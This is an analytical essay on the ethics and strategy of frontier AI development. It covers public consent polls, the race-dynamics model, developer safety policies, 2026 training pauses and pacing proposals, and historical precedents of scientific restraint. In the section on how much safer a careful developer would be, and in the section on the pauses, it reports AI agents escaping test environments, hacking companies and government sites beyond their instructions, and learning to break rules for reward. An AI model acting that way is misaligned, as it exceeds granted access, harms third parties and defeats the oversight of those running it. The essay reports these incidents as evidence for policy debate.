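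| AP-NORC, 2026, in Ortutay and Sanders | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Poll results depend a good deal on wording. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which may have raised the 82%. The AI Policy Institute itself found that support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how it framed the question. The 64% in the first row combines the 30% who said never with the 34% who said only after confirmation of safety, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

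These polls are good evidence that most Americans do not consent to the present course, but they do not show that most would always refuse superintelligence. In the 2025 survey, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, while 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to. Nobody asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to end disease, ageing and death, and Decker's claim depends on the answer. Better information might not make people more willing. Among those who scored highest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, 79% counted possible extinction as a good reason to refrain, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers.

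In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, released the poll with its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry. Scientists' approval alone would not be enough, because even a safe superintelligence would transform everyone's life. But the statement does not specify how much buy-in is needed or from whom.

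The campaign also exaggerated its evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business processes.

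### People who will die without AI

Decker argues mainly that everyone will die anyway and that only advanced AI could prevent those deaths. He calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". If he is right, people who stop AI also condemn others to die of old age without asking their permission, which suggests a reply to the argument from consent.

One answer is that failing to rescue people is different from killing them. A chemist who gives up on a promising drug does not wrong its future patients the way a poisoner wrongs his victims. This distinction defends a developer who chooses to stop, but a government that bans AI also prevents other people from attempting the rescue. A dying patient who would gladly take the risk has a real complaint against that government.

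However, the patient can consent only to their own share of the risk. No hospital would allow a treatment that had a 5% chance of killing everyone in the building, even if one patient badly wanted it. Most people could still change their minds during a ban that lasts until the technology is safer, but nobody could after extinction. The tens of millions of people who die in each year of waiting lose that chance. This is a strong reason to keep the wait short and to let old and ill people vote on it, but it does not entitle a company to decide for them.

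Decker also calls people who object to imposing risks hypocrites, since they impose risks on others by driving to work. He thinks that once they start arguing about which risks are small enough, they have conceded that only consequences matter. They need not concede this, because under Hansson's condition the size of a risk matters, but each person must also get a fair bargain. Driving comes much closer to offering one than AI does.

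### The 1945 calculation

A few people have made a decision of this kind before. Some of the physicists developing the first atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the atmosphere. Calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely, and the physicists tested the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945.

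Häggström quotes the last sentence of a 1946 report by three of the physicists, which calls further work "highly desirable" because of the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments. That report was written after the test, though physicists had made earlier calculations. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled that the limit on acceptable risk was about three chances in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who did some of the early calculations, said there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere.

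The case is a weak precedent for AI developers. Even Compton's limit is more than 30,000 times lower than the bottom of Amodei's range. The physicists worked in secret for a government at war and could not have asked the public, whereas AI companies discuss the danger openly and could support a vote on it. The physicists could also calculate an answer from a well-tested theory. Häggström notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of spreading and gathering resources by itself, and called for further research. That judgement turned out to be right, but OpenAI had reached it by testing the model and had no theory for calculating when a later model would become dangerous.

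## The argument that a less careful developer would build it anyway

Developers who think AI might kill everyone usually defend building it by arguing that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing, so the public would face the danger anyway.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains one of the fullest versions of this argument. Anthropic expects many of the most serious problems to appear only in models close to human ability, and says that some safety methods work only on large models. It concludes that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, at a company that will put their findings into practice. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company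 in democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on.

OpenAI puts more weight on the benefits of competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

The argument depends on three claims: that someone will build powerful AI whatever this company does, that a careful company in the lead makes catastrophe less likely, and that joining the race does not speed it up enough to cancel the gain. Let q be the chance that the careful company leads, d the amount by which its leading lowers the risk, and a the risk it adds by speeding up the race. Taking part helps only if

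q × d > a.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the company has a 20% chance of leading, and that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it leads and 20% if someone else does. The gain is

0.20 × (20 − 15) = 1 percentage point,

so joining does harm if the acceleration adds more than one point. That would not take much. If safety research removes a fifth of the risk each year, bringing powerful AI forward by three months raises a 20% risk to

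20 / 0.8^(3/12) ≈ 21.1%.

The company may also help when it does not lead, because rivals can copy its safety methods. If that lowers the risk by half a point in the other 80% of cases, the gain rises to 1.4 points. But q should include only the extra chance that a careful developer leads, because overtaking an equally careful rival does not make anyone safer.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions that AI developers take. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large,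 ability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and that win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. No team wants to change its safety level when these effects balance:

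se/µ = 1/n,

s = µ/(en).

If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, they each choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a team's recklessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, so each has less reason to be careful.

The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1.

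| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. When all the teams know one another's abilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a lead of 0.1 when e is 1 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. The risk is therefore highest when the race is close and every team knows it. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many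 others.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally willing to cut corners, whereas Anthropic's argument is about a company that is less willing. We can add such a team to the model. With two ordinary teams that know neither their own ability nor each other's, and µ and e both 1, the risk is 50%. A third ordinary team would raise it to 67%. If the third team instead always takes full precautions, it wins less than 4% of the time, the other two become very slightly less careful, and the risk stays at about 50%. A careful company therefore does little good in this model unless it is also much more able than its rivals. It can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but then its winning reduces the risk by less.

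The model leaves out several reasons to take part. Precautions do not always slow a company down, since customers also want AI systems that follow instructions, and the model does not let rivals learn from a careful team's research. It also covers only accidents, not the risk that one company comes to dominate everyone else. Altman and Brockman may be right that having more competitors reduces that risk, even if it also makes it more likely that somebody loses control of an AI system.

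### Whether others would build it as fast

The claim that somebody will eventually build powerful AI is easier to defend than Amodei's claim that others would build it nearly as fast. The argument needs something close to Amodei's claim, because safety researchers could do a great deal with a delay of several years. Some evidence supports his claim. Several companies have models near the frontier, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that Chinese models anyone can download are closing the gap.

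However, Amodei also thinks governments could slow authoritarian countries by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. If chips are such a bottleneck, the obstacle to slowing AI is mainly political, though still large. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That same week, he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to share information about AI's dangers.

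Close rivals also make leading less valuable. If they are three months behind, a careful company does little to speed up AI development by taking part, but it has only three months before a less careful developer has a similar system. The company would have to use that time to do something lasting, such as finding a safety method that others adopt.

Another difficulty is that every company can make the same argument about the others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. At most one company can be the most responsible, so most of those that justify themselves this way must be wrong about their own position. Each company that keeps building also gives the others a reason to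 continue.

### Whether safety-minded founders sped up the race

People who distrusted the existing AI developers have repeatedly founded their own, adding a competitor each time. Elon Musk helped to start OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared that Google would control AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as a main reason. Musk started xAI in 2023.

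Some of Anthropic's founders had already sped up AI progress a lot while at OpenAI. As Anthropic acknowledges, in 2019 they developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. They then led the work on GPT-3, which Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model. Google researchers had invented the type of neural network that GPT-3 used, so someone would have built a similar model eventually, but probably later.

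Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This is good evidence that its founders meant what they said about not speeding up the race. But the public soon had ChatGPT anyway, and Anthropic released Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. By April 2026, Anthropic led in at least one dangerous skill. That month it revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades.

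In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak finds the essay unpersuasive because it barely discusses incentives. He writes that founders, investors and employees would all be under great pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic did not explain how it would resist that pressure or how its work would affect other companies. Later events have strengthened his objection, since both Anthropic and OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars or more.

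Nobody can observe how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic, but over five years of work by a leading company has probably brought powerful AI forward by at least three months, which is enough to cancel the gain in the first illustration. However, the company's prospects have improved. If its chance of leading is now 40%, the gain is two points, and canceling it would take an acceleration of about five months.

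### How much safer a careful developer would be

The amount by which a careful leader lowers the risk, d, is just as uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nine days later Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models without their usual safeguards had broken into real computer systems after somebody mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

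These cases differ in detail and are too few to rank the two companies, but they show that a company founded for the sake of safety has had the same kind of failure as its main rival. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, has said publicly that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Marks says researchers can only "nudge" models towards better behaviour. If even the careful company does not know how to make superintelligence safe, its main advantage would be that it is more willing to wait until somebody does.

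In 2023 Anthropic said it would commit to developing models beyond certain levels of ability only if they met safety standards, and it made this a formal policy later that year. In 2026 it dropped its promise to release models only if it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone and that it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to the news site Attack of the Fanboy. Anthropic now promises to be more open about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It says it will delay development if it thinks both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

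Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. Its reasoning has some merit, since a company in second place cannot protect the world by stopping while the leader goes on. But in the race model, the danger is greatest when two teams are nearly level. Each can then sincerely believe that the other is ahead, so if both followed Anthropic's new condition, neither would stop.

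The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in 2023. It said that if nobody could make advanced AI safe, its role would be to warn others and help prevent dangerous AI from being built. If making it safe were nearly impossible, the right response might include halting progress in the meantime. Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in one of these situations unless it had enough evidence that it was not. Hubinger's remarks suggest that it still lacks that evidence.

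### The pauses of August and September 2026

The companies have nevertheless stopped some of their work for short periods. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) and other outlets reported in August. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success. Both companies traced their incidents partly to this stage, because a model can learn to break the rules to earn the reward.

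Anthropic had argued that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Most of the training had resumed by then, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and no team could go back to its old job until it met set targets.

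OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on several US government websites. In one case the agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to pause again.

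These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop without falling behind. Each of the two leaders halted important work for weeks and remained a leader. However, they paused at roughly the same time, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. Neither halted everything, and each decided for itself when to start again. On 28 August, soon after its first pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

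Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the first pause was a good sign. She argued that pacing AI means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted more than ad hoc decisions. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading companies. All three pauses followed an incident, and a company that pauses only after an incident is relying on the first serious failure being small enough to survive.

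### Proposals for joint limits

Staff at the leading companies had asked for something more systematic in July. Over 1,300 of them eventually signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories warn that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI deliberately.

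The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the companies gave up little by endorsing a request for tools. But the letter changes the argument, because a company can no longer treat the race as inevitable when its own chief executive has said publicly that governments could help to control it.

In November Pachocki proposed a way to measure how far each company had got. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word of a text of N words, then

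perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing at random from eight words. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

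Altman and Brockman supported the idea on 30 November, saying there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human ability and that these could rise as safeguards improve. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair if companies set the safety standards themselves and can lower them under pressure, as Anthropic did with its promise to wait. Otherwise it is too harsh, because a limit that rises only when a company has met a demanding standard could hold progress back for years.

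Amodei called for a "speed limit" the same day, less than a year after writing that substantially slowing AI was untenable. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If safety research removes a fifth of the risk each year and rivals wait too, a six-week delay would lower a 20% risk by about half a percentage point.

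Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's answer to the perplexity proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, so companies under such a limit could keep improving their models through that training. This is worrying because Anthropic and OpenAI both partly blamed reinforcement learning for the summer's incidents.

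Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, progress that would normally take a year would take about

12 / 0.52 ≈ 23 months.

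Ivanov doubts that the result carries over reliably, and a shift of effort towards reinforcement learning could well make the true delay shorter.

Publishing the figures also carries the danger, identified by Armstrong and colleagues, that companies will take fewer precautions when they can see how close their rivals are. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He is probably right if an agreement follows, since nobody can enforce a limit without knowing who has crossed it. If no agreement follows, companies will know more about their rivals' progress and still race as fast as before.

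In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. It plans to give several outside organisations the same access to its systems that its own risk assessors have. Outsiders could then check a company's claims, which matters more to a wary competitor than the choice of measure.

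### The case for stopping alone

A company that stopped training more capable models could stay in business by selling the ones it has. The revenue would pay for safety research for a while, though customers would gradually leave for better products.

A careful developer that stopped might do more good through its example than it would have done through its research. Governments have reason to discount warnings from companies that carry on building, and Landymore mocked Altman's warnings for that reason. A leading developer that gave up billions of dollars because it thought the next model was too dangerous would be much harder to ignore. Stopping would also remove a competitor. In the race model with µ and e both 1, going from three ordinary teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 50%.

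There is also a moral objection. A hired killer cannot defend himself by saying that his client had somebody else ready to do the job. Likewise, if developers wrong people by risking their lives without consent, a company may be obliged not to do so even if others will. The comparison is imperfect, because the killer does not make his victim any safer by taking the job, while a careful developer might lower the risk to everyone. But a company can use that defence only if it has good evidence that it does lower the risk.

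The main argument against stopping alone is that the most careful company is the most likely to do it, leaving less careful companies to develop AI. Its researchers would lose access to the best models, and some would move to its rivals. In Gan's model, too, a long pause achieves far less if only the leader observes it. The case for stopping is therefore stronger for a company that is behind or no more careful than its rivals, because the world loses little when it leaves.

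### Building only while seeking an agreement

A developer could also stay in the race only on condition that it seriously tries to end it. Whether this can succeed depends on what the companies want. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does. If that is right, only an outside authority with real penalties can hold them to a limit. But many who signed the July letter appear to want to slow down as long as everyone else does. Companies with that preference mostly need proof that the others have slowed down, which is easier to provide than punishment.

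A company could test this argument by publicly promising to stop at a given level of ability if named competitors did the same and let inspectors check. If they refused, the company could carry on, but they could no longer use the excuse that nobody else would stop. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause in that situation.

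Anthropic took a partial step in August when it said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Pachocki favours binding rules as well as voluntary restraint. But such statements are easy to make, and a company can repeat them for years while it builds the thing it warns about. It would give better evidence that it meant them by supporting a specific law that could stop its own next model, especially while it was ahead and had the most to lose. It would also have to say in advance what level of risk would make it stop if talks on an agreement failed, because otherwise seeking an agreement becomes one more reason to carry on.

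## What happened when scientists restrained dangerous research

Amodei's claim that stopping AI is untenable is partly a prediction about how people behave when a technology is both useful and dangerous. Scientists and governments have faced such technologies before, and they have sometimes held back.

### Secrecy about nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom releases two neutrons whenever a neutron hits it, and those two hit more atoms, the reaction can grow until it gives off an enormous amount of energy. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the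 version he had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science.

Szilard, by then in New York, tried again in January 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote when it is the chance of dying. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it. People who agree on a 10% risk from AI can also disagree about which response is cautious.

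In March two teams at Columbia, one of them Szilard's, found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard and his friends then proposed that journals record the date on which each fission paper arrived but delay printing it. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to follow the majority. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined too, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

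Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team expected nuclear power stations long before bombs and feared losing the money to develop them if others published first. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. Weart thinks the plan might have seemed more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to Joliot about it. Fermi had written to him that February but hadn't mentioned secrecy. A misleading American news release had also led the French to believe that the main result was already public.

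In April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments. Columbia published too. Szilard says the head of its physics department decided to publish partly because Rabi thought the results had leaked to Illinois. In fact, the physicist there who knew the results had promised to keep them secret.

Another attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists. The committee held back the sensitive ones and expected to publish them later with their original dates. Germany was defeating France at the time, and scientists who would have objected six months earlier now agreed. Fermi had already withheld, under protest, a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and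 would therefore suit a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

Secrecy therefore probably slowed Germany, but it did not slow the United States, because the physicists had agreed to stop publishing their research but kept doing it.

### Objectors inside the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he heard the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that he then had no reason to stay. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the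 only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat asked colleagues who had shared his fear of Germany why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Security officers had compiled a file accusing Rotblat of spying. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure made no visible difference to the project, but one silent resignation is poor evidence of what would have happened if fifty scientists had openly refused to work.

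Scientists in Chicago stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It warned that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years and that other countries might catch up in three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. To prevent an arms race, the report suggested that international agents at the mines ration uranium ore, because "no paper agreement can be sufficient". The report did not persuade the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, or his advisers, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

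Szilard then asked President Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. According to the introduction to the Nuclear Museum's copy, *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used these lists for retaliation.

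The scientists had much less power in 1945 than in 1939. Before the war, a few physicists could have delayed the crucial measurements, but by July 1945 the army had a working bomb and no longer needed Szilard's agreement.

### The pause in recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other American scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

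Nobody could enforce this request, but Berg later said scientists everywhere had observed it. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned the rules into guidelines in 1976. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested the danger was smaller than biologists had feared.

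The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and they had plenty of other work to do. Compliance became harder once money and fame were at stake. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used carrier DNA before NIH had approved it, then destroyed the results and started again.

Relaxing the rules later does not show that the pause was a mistake, since biologists did not know in 1974 how large the danger was. But Asilomar's organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and most of the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the research.

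### Government limits on virology

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it.

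The effect of the pause depended heavily on how officials interpreted it. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project combining bat coronaviruses, with some of the work done in Wuhan. It required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, so it relied on them to disclose their own results. In 2021 NIH said that the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report such a result immediately, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have become it.

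The current rules are stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven results, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment, if that result could seriously harm society. Researchers must declare in writing whether the ban covers their work, and an independent board reviews doubtful cases. The board may also check up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. Anyone who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science funding for five years.

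Even some people who wanted tighter rules dislike these. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch says the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A rule that stops useful and fairly safe work gives scientists a reason to oppose restraint in general.

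The policy also depends on public money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that federal rules generally do not cover private research, apart from controls on listed pathogens and toxins. According to the policy, stopping all such work would take a new law. A funding ban can restrain a university virologist, but it would do little to restrain an AI company with private investors.

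### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might cause "pervasive lethal infections" among plants and animals, including people (quoted in Slashdot, *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*).

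Some of the authors had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. They believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Their decision was unusual because they gave up a goal of their own before anyone had shown it was achievable. They also gave up less than they would have by stopping later. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think the technology is more than ten years away.

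ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund attempts to make mirror organisms, and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The American academies held a workshop on the subject and published *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but 虎嗅网 reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours a code of conduct and voluntary pledges first, with stronger government action later.

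Scientists still disagree about which mirror-life research to restrict. BBC Science Focus reports that mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body and could make good drugs, and that laboratories have already built several basic parts of mirror life, including enzymes. Chemists can make small mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so a ban on mirror organisms would give up few of the expected benefits. A ban on every enzyme that might help to build such an organism would give up many more of them.

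Checking compliance is also difficult. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy cannot work, because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and that the United States should engage China first. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror organisms. Detection would help after a release, but inspectors would need to discover the work before anyone makes an organism that could escape.

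### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded the weapons programme it banned. Much of the programme ran through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while Western governments suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected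 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still working on them in secret. Inspections would have made Soviet cheating harder and helped the Americans show that they had stopped.

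Nuclear weapons treaties do provide for inspectors, and these treaties have worked better. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it now. Inspection is only part of the reason, since several countries rely on an ally's weapons instead of building their own.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these cases on four conditions that should make restraint easier. The entries are rough judgements.

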